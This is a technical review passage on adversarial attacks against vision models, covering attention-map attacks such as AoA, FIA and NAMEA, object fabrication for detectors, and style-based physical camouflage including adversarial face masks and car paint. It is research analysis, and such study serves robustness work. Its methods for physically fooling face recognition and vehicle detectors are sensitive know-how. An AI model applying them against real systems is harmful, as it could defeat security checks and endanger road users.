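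## Moving the model's attention away from an object

In the attacks in this section, the attacker looks for a small change to the image that weakens the attention map for the correct class or shifts it to another part of the picture. These attacks can change any pixel, whereas a masked attack uses an attention map to decide which pixels may change.

Attacks move a model's attention away from an object mainly so that the perturbation will transfer to other models. If many networks rely on the same part of a photograph, a perturbation that disrupts one network's attention map may also disrupt the others'.

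### Four losses on an attention map

Chen, He and colleagues (2020) proposed Attack on Attention (AoA) in *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet*. AoA computes its attention map with layer-wise relevance propagation rather than Grad-CAM. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output for a class and works backwards layer by layer, dividing the output among the units that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. The resulting map $h(x,y)$, for image $x$ and class $y$, is as detailed as the image.

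They tried four losses for the attack to minimise. Below, $x_0$ is the original image, $y_o$ is the correct class, $y_s$ is the class with the second-highest probability, and $\lVert h\rVert_1$ is the sum of the map's absolute values.

The suppress loss is the total for the correct class:

$$L_{supp} = \lVert h(x,y_o)\rVert_1.$$

The distract loss ignores the total and responds only to the map's shape. It divides each map by its largest value and rewards distance from the original:

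$$L_{dstc} = -\left\lVert \frac{h(x,y_o)}{\max h(x,y_o)} - \frac{h(x_0,y_o)}{\max h(x_0,y_o)} \right\rVert_1.$$

Suppose the original map has the values (4, 2, 0) at three positions. Dividing by its largest value gives (1, 0.5, 0). If the map is halved to (2, 1, 0), the same division again gives (1, 0.5, 0), so the distract loss stays at zero. If the peak moves to the other side, the map becomes (0, 2, 4), which gives (0, 0.5, 1) after division and a loss of −2.

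The boundary loss compares the correct class with the runner-up, and the logarithmic boundary loss does the same with logarithms:

$$L_{bdry} = \lVert h(x,y_o)\rVert_1 - \lVert h(x,y_s)\rVert_1, \qquad L_{log} = \log\lVert h(x,y_o)\rVert_1 - \log\lVert h(x,y_s)\rVert_1.$$

Suppose the totals are 8 for the correct class and 2 for the runner-up. The boundary loss is 6 and the logarithmic loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. In a network whose maps are ten times larger, the totals are 80 and 20, so the boundary loss rises to 60 while the logarithmic loss stays at 1.39. The boundary loss can also fall without real progress. Halving both maps lowers it from 6 to 3, although the correct class still has four times the runner-up's total.

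The final AoA loss adds cross-entropy, $L_{ce}$, the loss that PGD normally raises:

$$L_{AoA} = L_{log} - 1000\,L_{ce}.$$

Chen and colleagues chose the factor of 1,000 so that the two terms vary by similar amounts across images. A fixed factor is easier to set when the attention term does not depend on the map's scale.

None of these losses specifies an object or a place. In a photograph of two dogs of the same breed, the map for that breed covers both dogs, so the attack acts on both. To aim at one dog, the attacker would have to sum the map over only that dog's pixels, much as Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' method acts on the self-attention of one region's patches. The suppress loss also resembles a standard attack. The map divides up the network's output for a class, so lowering the map's total is closely related to lowering the class's score.

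### How well AoA transfers

To compare the losses, Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on ResNet50 for 1,000 ImageNet images and tested them on seven other convolutional networks. Each attack stopped once the root-mean-square change per pixel exceeded 7 of 255 brightness steps, so all the perturbations were about equally large. With every loss, the perturbations fooled ResNet50 almost every time. The table gives the percentage of images that each target model misclassified.

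| Target model | PGD | Suppress | Distract | Boundary | Logarithmic | AoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 50.2 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| VGG19 | 54.2 | 57.2 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| ResNet152 | 46.8 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 44.0 | 59.2 | 63.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 38.7 | 43.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 | 50.1 | 53.3 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 35.6 | 41.6 | 40.0 | 32.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Xception | 37.4 | 40.9 | 41.6 | 31.7 | 48.0 | 50.9 |
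| NASNetLarge | 28.4 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 21.7 | 36.3 | 41.0 |

Averaged over the seven targets, the error rate rises from 44.1% with PGD to 54.1% with the logarithmic loss and 57.4% with the full AoA loss, so most of the gain comes from the attention term. However, the boundary loss also attacks attention, and it did worse than PGD on every target.

Chen and colleagues suggested that the logarithm helps because map values differ a lot between models. This can be only part of the explanation, because the suppress loss also depends on the map's scale, yet it transferred better than the boundary loss. AoA also divides each gradient by its average size before taking a step, so multiplying the whole boundary loss by ten would not change the step. The logarithm also changes the balance between the two maps. If the correct class's map totals 8 and the runner-up's totals 2, the logarithm multiplies their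 gradients by 1/8 and 1/2, so the attack puts four times as much relative weight on strengthening the runner-up's map.

Other choices matter as much as the loss. With VGG19 as the surrogate, plain PGD fooled NASNetLarge on 63.9% of images, far more than AoA did with ResNet50. Adding up gradients from several dimmed copies of the image also improves transfer. With this change, PGD averaged 58.0% across the seven targets, about the same as AoA alone. The gains from AoA and dimmed copies largely add up, and the two together averaged 71.8%.

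Chen and colleagues used this combined version, with VGG19 as the surrogate, to make DAmageNet, a public dataset with an altered copy of each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. All 13 ordinary networks they tested misclassified more than 85% of the altered images, compared with 18% to 39% of the originals. Five networks trained with adversarial examples still misclassified 71% to 82% of the altered images.

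One network combined adversarial training with layers that filter noise out of its feature maps, and its error rate rose only from 32.2% to 35.4%. DAmageNet therefore does not exploit a weakness that every network shares. A good score on it is also limited evidence of robustness, because its images are fixed and an attacker could compute new perturbations against the network being tested.

### Weighting internal features

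An attacker can also target the features used to make an attention map. According to Zou and colleagues, a 2020 attack by Wu and colleagues computes attention weights to disrupt important features that convolutional networks share.

The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) develops this idea in more detail. *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Guo et al., 2021) argues that earlier attacks on internal features distorted all of them indiscriminately, including features that only the surrogate uses. FIA first estimates which features matter. It makes 30 copies of the original image, blanks out a random 30% of the pixels in each, and computes, for each copy, the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the features of one middle layer. The average of the 30 gradients gives a weight for each feature at each position.

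Suppose a feature on the object has gradients of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8 in three copies, while a feature in the background has 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The two look equally important in the first copy, but their averages across all three are 0.8 and 0, so only the feature on the object keeps its weight.

With these weights $\bar\Delta$ and the layer's features $f_k$, the attack minimises

$$L_{FIA} = \sum \bar\Delta \odot f_k(x+\delta).$$

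FIA lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative weights. Like HiResCAM, it multiplies gradients and features position by position, but it computes the weights only once, from the original image, whereas AoA recomputes its map at every step.

If FIA used the gradient of the unaltered image instead of the average, its loss would be close to the class score. In a linear network without constant terms, the sum of each feature multiplied by its effect on the score is exactly the score. The averaging is therefore the main new part of the method, and an ablation by Wang and colleagues supports this. FIA transferred much better than both a version that used the raw gradient and one that distorted features without weights.

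They tested FIA on 1,000 images, with perturbations limited to 16 out of 255 brightness steps. The table compares it with a standard iterative attack that keeps a running average of its gradients, and with an attack that pushes the features as far as possible from their original values. The numbers are percentages of images misclassified.

| Surrogate | Target | Standard attack | Unweighted features | FIA |
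|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 64.9 |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 38.6 | 38.5 | 71.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | 36.1 | 45.9 | 68.9 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 84.4 | 73.0 | 95.3 |

An attack that transfers better can succeed less often on the surrogate model. On Inception-ResNet-v2, FIA's white-box success rate was 89.2%, compared with 99.3% for the standard attack.

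FIA transferred best when it targeted middle layers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to early layers not having formed features for whole objects yet, and late layers being too specific to one network. Against one adversarially trained network, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, FIA succeeded on 23.5% of images, less than the 31.4% reached by a combination of older transfer techniques. Adding those techniques to FIA raised its rate to 50.9%.

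### Making a detector find an object that is not there

Attackers can also use feature weights to add evidence for an object rather than remove it. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack meant to make a detector report an object that is not in the picture, such as a cat. Earlier targeted attacks on detectors changed the label of an object the detector had already found, so they could not work on an empty scene.

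The method needs a second picture, the guide image, which contains the object to fabricate. The attack pushes the features of the altered image towards those of the guide, but copying all of them would bring along the guide's background. Two sets of weights filter the features. The class weight $w^c_i$ is the Grad-CAM weight of feature channel $i$ for the object's class, with negative values set to zero. The spatial weight $w^s_i$ is the channel's own value at each position in the guide image, again without negative values, because features tend to be stronger on objects than on background. For a feature map of height $H$ and width $W$, the loss is

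$$L = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_i \left| w^c_i\, w^s_i \left(v^{adv}_i - v^{g}_i\right)\right|^2,$$

where $v^{adv}_i$ and $v^g_i$ are the features of the altered image and the guide, and the sum also runs over positions.

Suppose a channel has a class weight of 0.5, and at one position its value is 4 in the guide and 1 in the altered image. The combined weight is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the position adds $(2\times(1-4))^2 = 36$ to the sum. Where the guide's value is zero, the combined weight is also zero, so the position adds nothing to the sum, whatever the altered image's value is there.

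The comparison runs position by position, so the false object should appear where the real one is in the guide image. The attack can change any pixel within an $L_\infty$ budget and targets a location through its objective rather than a pixel mask. However, the loss does not protect objects already in the scene. If one of them is where the false object should appear, the attack overwrites its features, which could cause unintended changes.

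Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5, using everyday photographs from COCO and driving scenes from BDD100K. They reported that it succeeded more often than an earlier targeted attack, which they had to adapt for scenes without objects. The same loss can produce a universal perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model detect the false object in many images.

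### A network can be wrong without its attention moving

Chen and colleagues explained AoA partly by saying that a network fails when its attention loses focus, though networks can be fooled in other ways too. In *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, Kotyan and Vargas (2021) attacked a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and compared its Grad-CAM maps before and after the attack.

After PGD, the map for the class that the network now predicted covered the same region that the map for the correct class had covered before the attack. The map for the correct class was heavily distorted. PGD had changed which class the features in that region supported. When an attack changed only a few pixels, but changed them strongly, the map for the wrong class concentrated around those pixels or shifted away from them, and the map for the correct class hardly changed.

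This contradicts the idea that fooling a network requires moving its attention off the object, and it means that a heat map centred on the right object does not show that the network has recognised it. But the evidence is only example pictures, with no measurement of overlap. CIFAR-10 images are also just 32 pixels wide, and the object often fills much of the frame, so the map has little room to move.

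The study examines one network at a time, so it does not test whether different networks rely on the same regions. AoA assumes that they do in order to transfer between networks, and Chen and colleagues illustrated this assumption with heat maps from three convolutional networks for three images. Later results are more mixed.

### Agreement on the correct class but not on the wrong one

Even among convolutional networks, the image regions that classifiers rely on overlap only partly. Gu and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues, who observed that these regions differ between classifiers, especially after adversarial training. Dong and colleagues therefore computed perturbations that work for many slightly shifted copies of the image, so that success depends less on the exact position of the regions the surrogate uses.

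Targeted attacks face a further difficulty because attention for the chosen wrong class varies widely between models, as Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) found in *Everywhere Attack*. They accept that attention for the correct class tends to overlap, citing Wu and colleagues (2020). In one example, an attack computed on VGG16 built up evidence for a marmoset on the lower part of a flower crown. ResNet50's Grad-CAM map for "marmoset" was brightest at the lower right of the picture, and the attack did not transfer.

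Everywhere is designed to place evidence for the wrong class in many parts of the image at once. At each step it divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid and picks nine of the 16 blocks at random. For each chosen block, it makes a copy of the image in which everything outside that block is a neutral colour. It then computes one update that pushes all nine copies and the full image towards the same wrong class, so that each block comes to produce that class on its own.

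To measure agreement, Zeng and colleagues kept only the brightest parts of each Grad-CAM map, above two thirds of its maximum, and calculated

$$C = \frac{|A_{target}\cap A_{surrogate}|}{|A_{target}|},$$

the share of the target model's bright area that the surrogate's bright area covers. The table gives this coverage, averaged over 200 images, for attacks computed on VGG16 with and without the Everywhere method. It also gives the share of images for which the target model answered with the chosen wrong class.

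| Target model | Coverage before | Coverage with Everywhere | Success before | Success with Everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.378 | 0.645 | 0.3% | 16.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 0.383 | 0.638 | 0.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.251 | 0.504 | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Coverage and success rise together, but coverage explains only part of the result. With Everywhere, Inception-v3 has a coverage of 0.504, yet the attack still almost always fails. Coverage also rises whenever the surrogate's bright area grows. A bright area that filled a random half of the image would cover about half of the target's area on average, even if the two models did not agree at all. This makes $C$ a poor measure of agreement, though it does not matter to the attacker, because the method is meant to spread the evidence widely.

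The method also improved stronger attacks. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, an attack that directly raises the wrong class's score succeeded on 38.6% of images on average, and Everywhere raised this to 49.7%. On the transformer Swin, the rate rose from 13.4% to 28.8%. Both versions ran for the same number of steps, but Everywhere processes ten images per step instead of one. Some of the gain could come from this extra variety.

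These results limit the premise behind AoA without contradicting it. AoA weakens the map for the correct class, and Zeng and colleagues accept that different models' maps overlap for that class. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer cannot count on the same overlap.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

The clearest evidence against shared attention comes from comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers. In the noise experiment by Zou and colleagues, the large drop on other convolutional networks supports the premise of shared attention within that family, but the gap between convolutional networks and transformers contradicts it across families.

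Zou and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the different models' attention maps overlapped heavily, even across the two families, once noise covered ResNet-18's main area. The models may therefore rely first on different regions but use more similar ones when those are missing.

Their attack, called NAMEA, uses the areas that a surrogate does not attend to. It has four surrogates, two small transformers and two convolutional networks, and computes two gradients in each round. The first is an ordinary gradient on the whole image. For the second, the attack covers the surrogate's Grad-CAM area with random noise, so that the surrogate has to classify the image from what remains. It then adds the two gradients together, using the second only outside the covered area:

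$$g = g_{whole} + g_{rest}\odot(1-M),$$

where $M$ is 1 inside the surrogate's attention area and 0 elsewhere.

Removing the second gradient lowered the average success rate by 9.2 points, and removing the first lowered it by 7.4. Zou and colleagues also tested whether any second view of the image would work as well. Attention areas used again, random patches, and randomly shuffled and rotated blocks all did worse than the non-attention areas. This comparison is better evidence than a success rate alone because it separates the effect of the chosen area from the benefit of more varied inputs.

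NAMEA's advantage shrinks when the basic attack is stronger. With a simple iterative update, it beat the best competing method by 13.8 points on transformers and 8.7 on convolutional networks. When every method also used momentum and random image resizing, those leads fell to 5.4 and 5.2 points, respectively.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Danger Zone*, started from the opposite assumption, that convolutional networks and transformers share sensitive regions that an attacker can find by combining their maps. Their method, JAD, takes Grad-CAM maps from VGG-16 and self-attention maps from a vision transformer. It scales each to values between 0 and 1 and computes a weighted average:

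$$A = w_{cnn}A_{cnn} + w_{vit}A_{vit}.$$

The weights add up to one, and the map with the higher average brightness gets the larger weight.

A weighted average does not pick out what two maps share. With equal weights, a position that scores 1 in one map and 0 in the other gets 0.5, and so does a position that scores 0.5 in both. Multiplying the maps would separate these cases, giving 0 and 0.25. The weighting also favours whichever map is more spread out, because a broad map has a higher average brightness. In Li and colleagues' example, the combined map looks more like a union of the two maps than an overlap, because VGG-16's map covers a small part of a dog's face, while the combined map also takes in the eyes, ears and outline.

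The combined map helps train a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in steps. Training rewards the model for concentrating changes where the map is bright. JAD uses no attention map during the attack. It queries the target model, tries several candidate images at each step and keeps the most damaging one. On ImageNet it fooled six networks from both families on 95% to 100% of images, using 1 to 17 queries on average. Because the queries tailor the attack to each target, these rates are weak evidence of whether the networks share attention.

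Li and colleagues' tests suggest that a shared map has limited value. Adding the attention term to the training with a weight of 1 lowered success. A weight of 5 gave the best results, and larger weights mostly did worse. They also tried guiding the attack with an attention map from the other family, for example a transformer's map in an attack on a convolutional network. This reduced success in some configurations, and an attack with no map sometimes did better. They concluded that the map had directed the changes to regions the target model did not use, and removed this guidance from the final method.

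## Hiding a large perturbation in a natural style

Most of the perturbations described so far are faint and reach the model as part of an image file. To fool a model that receives its images from a camera, an attacker has to put the change on a real object, and faint changes often don't survive printing and photographing. *Stealthy Physical Masked Face Recognition Attack via Adversarial Style Optimization* (Gong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which printed perturbations could still fool a network, but success dropped sharply when the viewpoint shifted or the camera added noise. Physical attacks therefore tend to use larger changes.

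Suppose a perturbation raises one pixel by 8 brightness steps and lowers its neighbour by 8. If the camera blurs the two together, the change averages out to zero. A stain that darkens both pixels by 60 is still there after the same blur.

Such a stain is easy to see, so the attacker needs it to look ordinary. People expect rust on road signs, dirt on walls and patterns on clothes, and style transfer can make a large change look like one of these. The IAP patch described earlier was meant to go unnoticed, whereas a style-based attack leaves the change visible but makes it look like part of the object.

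### The four losses in AdvCam

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) presents a method of this kind, AdvCam. It searches for an altered image that minimises

$$L = L_{style} + L_{content} + L_{smooth} + \lambda L_{adv}.$$

The style loss compares Gram matrices, as in ordinary style transfer. The attacker supplies a reference picture, such as a photograph of rust, and the loss pulls the altered region towards that picture's colours and textures.

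The content loss keeps the shapes in the region recognisable, so the lettering on a rusty sign stays readable. It matters less on a blank wall, where there is little to preserve.

The smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$L_{smooth} = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(x_{i,j}-x_{i+1,j})^2+(x_{i,j}-x_{i,j+1})^2}.$$

A single pixel that differs from a flat background by 10 steps adds about 34 to this sum. A solid block of 10 by 10 such pixels adds about 394, or about 4 per pixel. The term therefore favours solid patches over speckle, and a blurry camera also preserves solid patches better than speckle.

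The adversarial loss is the usual classification loss, targeted or untargeted, and $\lambda$ sets its weight against the other three terms.

These goals conflict less than they might seem to, because rearranging a texture leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, as the example with two positions showed. Many layouts of rust spots have the same style loss, and the adversarial loss can steer the optimisation towards one that fools the classifier. The content and smoothness losses narrow the choice but still leave many possible layouts.

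AdvCam applies a region mask at every optimisation step. For attacks through a camera, it also simulates viewing conditions by randomly rotating, resizing and recolouring the altered object before computing the adversarial loss. A pattern that fools the classifier from only one angle then has a high loss at most steps, so the optimisation moves away from it.

### Choosing the region and style by hand

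In AdvCam, the attacker decides where in the scene a stain or pattern would be plausible, draws the mask and picks the reference picture. The method uses no attention map, and the optimisation only determines the pixels inside the mask. In terms of the three meanings of "aimed", a person aims the perturbed region, while the objective is still the class score of the whole image.

Later methods automate parts of this work. Treu and colleagues, in *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation* (2021), find attackable clothing regions automatically, and *LocalStyleFool* (2024) ranks video regions by their gradients and area. *AdvTiles* (2026) builds clothing camouflage from learnable tiles. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) restyles vehicles to match their surroundings but does not explicitly model their 3D geometry or materials.

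### Region size and human judgements

The main digital test of AdvCam used 2,000 ImageNet images, with regions from 40 to 120 pixels wide. Enlarging the region raised the success rate by up to 40%, and giving the adversarial loss more weight raised it by up to 20%. The fixed-budget argument predicts this effect of size. If the regions are square, the widest covers nine times the area of the narrowest.

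This test used randomly placed regions and random styles, so it measures how much area the attack needs, but not whether a person's choice of place and style helps. *Adversarial Camouflage* also shows examples in which the camouflage covers part of the background and the classifier still mislabels the object. This agrees with the background attacks by Rothberg and colleagues and by Li and Chen.

For the human study, 130 people judged whether images looked natural. The comparison included PGD and a conspicuous adversarial patch.

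| Attack | Images in the study | Judged natural |
|---|---|---|
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% |
| PGD | 132 | 77.3% |
| Adversarial patch | 101 | 19.0% |

AdvCam's lead over the patch is very large, but its lead over PGD is only 3.4 points. The comparison with PGD is still useful because people accepted AdvCam's large changes about as often as PGD's faint ones, which would be of little use on a real sign.

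The numbers of images differ because the researchers removed failed attacks before the study. The three groups therefore did not contain the same pictures, and the percentages apply only to successful attacks. This matters because raising $\lambda$ makes AdvCam succeed more often but gives less weight to appearance. A stricter comparison would use the same pictures for every method and report naturalness at equal success rates.

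The results also depend on what participants are asked. In Dutta and Zhang's study, people saw the original beside the altered version and nearly always spotted masked PGD. It is much easier for an altered image to be judged natural, though that test may be closer to how a driver sees a rusty sign.

### Changing style features instead of pixels

AdvCam copies a style from a reference picture. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) instead search for a small change to the image's existing style that makes the model fail. They describe style by the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel, which is simpler than using a Gram matrix.

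An encoder, made from the early layers of a trained network, turns the image into features. If $B_{p,c}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $p$ and $\mu_c$ is the channel's mean, the attack replaces it with

$$B'_{p,c} = e^{s_c}(B_{p,c}-\mu_c)+e^{m_c}\mu_c .$$

The attacker optimises the numbers $s_c$ and $m_c$, neither of which may exceed a limit $\epsilon$ in size. $s_c$ stretches or shrinks the differences within the channel, and $m_c$ scales its mean. For example, if a channel has the values 1 and 3, its mean is 2. Stretching the differences by 1.5 and leaving the mean alone gives 0.5 and 3.5. The values stay in the same order, so the layout of the picture mostly survives.

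A decoder then turns the altered features back into an image. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class, giving it the features of one image with the means and standard deviations of the other. A variant of the attack restricts the new statistics to mixtures of those from a few example images, which keeps the style close to existing ones.

The method has no region mask. Each channel gets one pair of numbers for all positions, so the attacker cannot restyle a dog without also restyling the lawn. In the examples, the changes fell mostly on the main content, but the attacker did not control this.

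The pixel changes are large. In four examples, the most altered pixel changed by 121 to 192 of 255 brightness steps, far beyond the usual limit of 16. Xu and colleagues tested whether people noticed by showing participants an original and its altered version for three seconds and asking which was realistic. On average, participants chose the altered image 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference.

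That average includes weak settings that barely affected the model. When images only passed through the encoder and decoder, with no style change, participants chose the processed image 47.8% of the time and the model's accuracy was 78.1%. At the strongest setting, participants chose the processed image 35.8% of the time and accuracy was 4.7%. In a comparison on a hardened network, people preferred PGD's images to the style-based ones by 60% to 40%, but PGD succeeded on 58% of images and the style attack on 88%.

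Defences built for small pixel changes did poorly against the style attack. One network combined adversarial training with feature denoising, the type of defence that had resisted the DAmageNet images. Its accuracy fell from 61.25% to 12.5% under PGD and to 1.25% under the style attack. A detector that caught 99.6% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 caught only 0.04% of the style-based ones. These results show that robustness within a pixel budget is a poor guide to robustness against changes outside it. The style attack could change pixels much further than PGD could, so the comparison doesn't show that style is a more efficient direction of attack.

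### Letting the optimisation choose the style

Choosing a style by hand can waste effort because some styles suit a particular attack better than others. Gong and colleagues included the choice of style in the optimisation. In their attack, the attacker wears a printed face mask to make a face recognition system identify the attacker as a chosen person.

Such a system turns each face into a vector and accepts two photographs as the same person if their vectors are close enough. The attack trains a generator, a network that takes a plain mask pattern and a style and produces the adversarial mask. Its main loss measures how far the masked face's vector is from the target person's. The attack also uses content, style and smoothness losses like AdvCam's, and it penalizes pixel differences from the same mask styled without an attack. During training, software fits the mask to a 3D model of the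 face and varies the viewing conditions.

To select among $K$ styles, each style $k$ gets a weight $w_k$, and a softmax turns the weights into shares of a blend:

$$h_k=\frac{\exp(w_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j/\tau)}.$$

(The paper prints the formula with the division by $\tau$ outside the exponential, where it would cancel, so this is presumably what was meant.) With weights of 0.3 and 0.1, a $\tau$ of 1 gives shares of 0.55 and 0.45, while the 0.1 that Gong and colleagues used gives 0.88 and 0.12. The blend is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights while it trains the generator. The low $\tau$ keeps the blend close to a single style, and the finished mask uses only the style with the largest weight.

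For a set of 50 target people, the style-based masks succeeded 89.8% of the time, compared with 69.8% for AdvMask, which optimises a mask from a manually chosen pattern. Both attacks had full access to the recognition model. The gap was smaller for single targets, where success across four people ranged from 84.4% to 98.8% for the style-based masks and from 78.5% to 98.6% for AdvMask.

Ten volunteers then wore printed masks in front of a camera. The system misidentified them as the target in 85.25% of frames with the style-based mask, 76.75% with AdvMask, 7.25% with ordinary patterned masks and 3% with a surgical mask. The frames came from only ten people, with several per person for each mask, but the gap between adversarial and ordinary masks is too large for the small sample to explain.

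The evidence that the masks look natural is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. For one target, it was 0.91 for their masks and 0.66 for AdvMask. But the comparison image was the styled mask before the attack, and training explicitly rewards the generator for matching that image. A high score means the attack changed the pattern little, but it doesn't show that people would find the pattern normal. They did not run a human study.

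An ablation supports the same point. Removing the style loss lowered SSIM only from 0.913 to 0.899, while removing the pixel penalty lowered it to 0.834. The success rate stayed above 97% in both cases.

### Style as an aid to transfer

Other attacks use style transfer on the whole image to help a perturbation fool unseen models. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023) present STM, which makes 20 randomly restyled copies of the image at each step, mixes each in equal parts with the original, adds noise, and averages the loss gradients of the copies. STM uses the copies only to compute this average, which updates an ordinary perturbation of at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, so the finished image has faint noise but no visible change in style.

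The restyled copies keep the perturbation from depending too much on the textures that one surrogate uses. The table shows how attack success changed as Ge and colleagues added parts of the method, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Accuracy is the average for six classifiers on the copies before any attack.

| Images used for the gradients | Accuracy on them | Success on Inception-ResNet-v2 | Success on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
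|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 91.5% | 47.1% | 22.3% |
| Restyled copies | 30.5% | 55.3% | 36.5% |
| Restyled copies, style network fine-tuned | 50.6% | 70.3% | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned copies mixed with the original | 81.6% | 90.1% | 68.3% |

Variety helps most when classifiers can still recognise the copies. Fine-tuning trains the style network to produce images that four classifiers label correctly. Two of them, Inception-v4 and ResNet-101, are also targets in the main experiments, so those targets are not strictly unseen. The two models in the table were not among the four, so they are a fairer test. The best competing method reached 86.7% and 58.2% on them.

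*STAR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the style in the final image. It minimises an adversarial loss together with content, style, edge and smoothness losses over the whole image. Before each update, an inner loop looks for a small extra disturbance that would spoil the attack, and the update then improves the attack from that disturbed point. An attack that still works on the surrogate despite such disturbances is more likely to work on another model.

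With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, STAR fooled five other convolutional networks on 84% to 100% of ImageNet images, with an average of 94%. AdvST, an earlier style-based attack, averaged 66%. In a few Grad-CAM examples, the network's attention moved from the object to the background, although STAR's objective has no term for shifting attention.

STAR's ablation is hard to interpret because the reported numbers are inconsistent. The full method's SSIM is 0.83 in one place and 0.73 in another, and the success rate without the adversarial loss is 85% in the table but 71% in the text. Either success rate would mean that much of the effect comes from restyling alone. Ge and colleagues' results support this, since random restyling with no attack cut average accuracy from 91.5% to 30.5%.

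A test of an untargeted style attack needs a control that applies the same style without the adversarial loss. Otherwise, a high success rate may mean only that classifiers handle unusual textures badly. The control matters less for targeted attacks, because restyling alone will rarely produce the chosen wrong label.

### Masking during stylisation and afterwards

STM and STAR do not target a specific region. The simplest way to make a whole-image style attack local would be to stylise the entire image and paste only the chosen region onto the original. Work on ordinary style transfer shows why this gives a different result from using a mask of that region during stylisation.

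Suppose a feature has the values 0 and 0 outside the region and 4 and 8 inside it, and the reference style has a mean of 10. The whole image has a mean of 3, so a method that matches means over the whole image adds 7 everywhere. The region's values become 11 and 15, with a mean of 13 instead of 10, and pasting the region back doesn't correct this. A method that uses only the region's mean, which is 6, adds 4 and gets 8 and 12, with a mean of 10.

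*Improving Masked Style Transfer using Blended Partial Convolution* (Seyed, Cansever and Hart, 2025) builds the mask into every layer of a style network. Its partial convolutions average only over pixels inside the mask, so the surroundings cannot affect the region's style. A viewer compared this method with pasting on 500 images with random masks, and judged its style match better in 212 cases, about equal in 283 and worse in 5. The average style loss fell from 760 to 449. The benefit tended to be larger when the region's colours differed more from those of the whole image, which is consistent with the small example.

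Late masking can also make the attack fail. In the earlier four-pixel example, the margin was a weighted sum with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1. If the margin is 0.5, lowering all four pixels by 0.0625 reduces it to zero. Pasting only the first two altered pixels onto the original removes just 0.375, so the classification doesn't change. An attack that uses the mask throughout would lower those two pixels by about 0.083 each and remove the whole margin. AdvCam avoids the problem by applying its mask at each step, so the adversarial loss is always computed on the image the model will receive.

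When a picture combines several styles, they can also leak into each other's regions. *MAST* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) assigns different styles to different regions with a diffusion model, where each position draws on the content image and all the style images through one shared softmax. That softmax does not include the region masks, so nothing keeps a style in its region. In tests with two styles, positions well inside a region gave on average only 0.242 of their attention to the intended style, with 0.582 going to the content image and 0.175 to the other style.

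MAST adds a constant to all of a style's scores before the softmax. The constant is set separately at each position so that the intended style gets a weight of 0.9 and the content 0.1. Starting from the averages above, this raises the style's weight relative to the content's about 22-fold. Every score within a style rises by the same amount, so each position still draws on the same parts of the style image. Kang and colleagues also tried stylising the picture separately for each style and combining the results, but even the best of four ways of joining them left visible breaks between regions.

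Neither study attacks a model, but an attacker who wants a convincing stain also has to hide the seam at its edges. Seyed and colleagues roughly halved the sharpness of the seam by softening the mask's boundary and giving the network pixels from slightly beyond it. Softening changes pixels, including some outside the original mask, so doing it after the optimisation may undo part of the attack. The attacker therefore has to compute the adversarial loss on the blended image.

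## Using attention maps and styles together

Dual Attention Suppression (DAS, 2021) and *LocalStyleFool* (2024) each combine an attention map with some control over how the altered surface looks. DAS repaints a car and includes the attention map in its optimization objective. LocalStyleFool restyles parts of a video and uses the map to choose which parts to restyle.

### How DAS breaks up the attention map

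DAS renders a 3D model of a car from many viewpoints and adjusts the paint on part of the bodywork. For each rendered image, it uses a variant of Grad-CAM to compute an attention map for the correct class. *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and explains its losses.

The attack keeps the positions of the map that exceed a threshold and groups neighbouring ones into connected regions. With $K$ regions, it minimises

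$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k},$$

where $G_k$ is the sum of the map's values in region $k$, $N_k$ is the number of pixels in that region and $N$ is the number in the whole map.

Suppose a 100-pixel map has one region of 20 pixels at 0.8. The region's sum is 16, and 80 pixels lie outside it, so the loss is 16/80 = 0.2. If the attack turns this into two regions of 10 pixels at 0.4, each contributes 4/90, and their average is about 0.044. The table shows how other changes to the original map would affect the loss.

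| Bright regions in the map | Loss |
|---|---|
| One region of 20 pixels at 0.8 | 0.200 |
| The same region dimmed to 0.4 | 0.100 |
| Two regions of 10 pixels at 0.8 | 0.089 |
| Two regions of 10 pixels at 0.4 | 0.044 |
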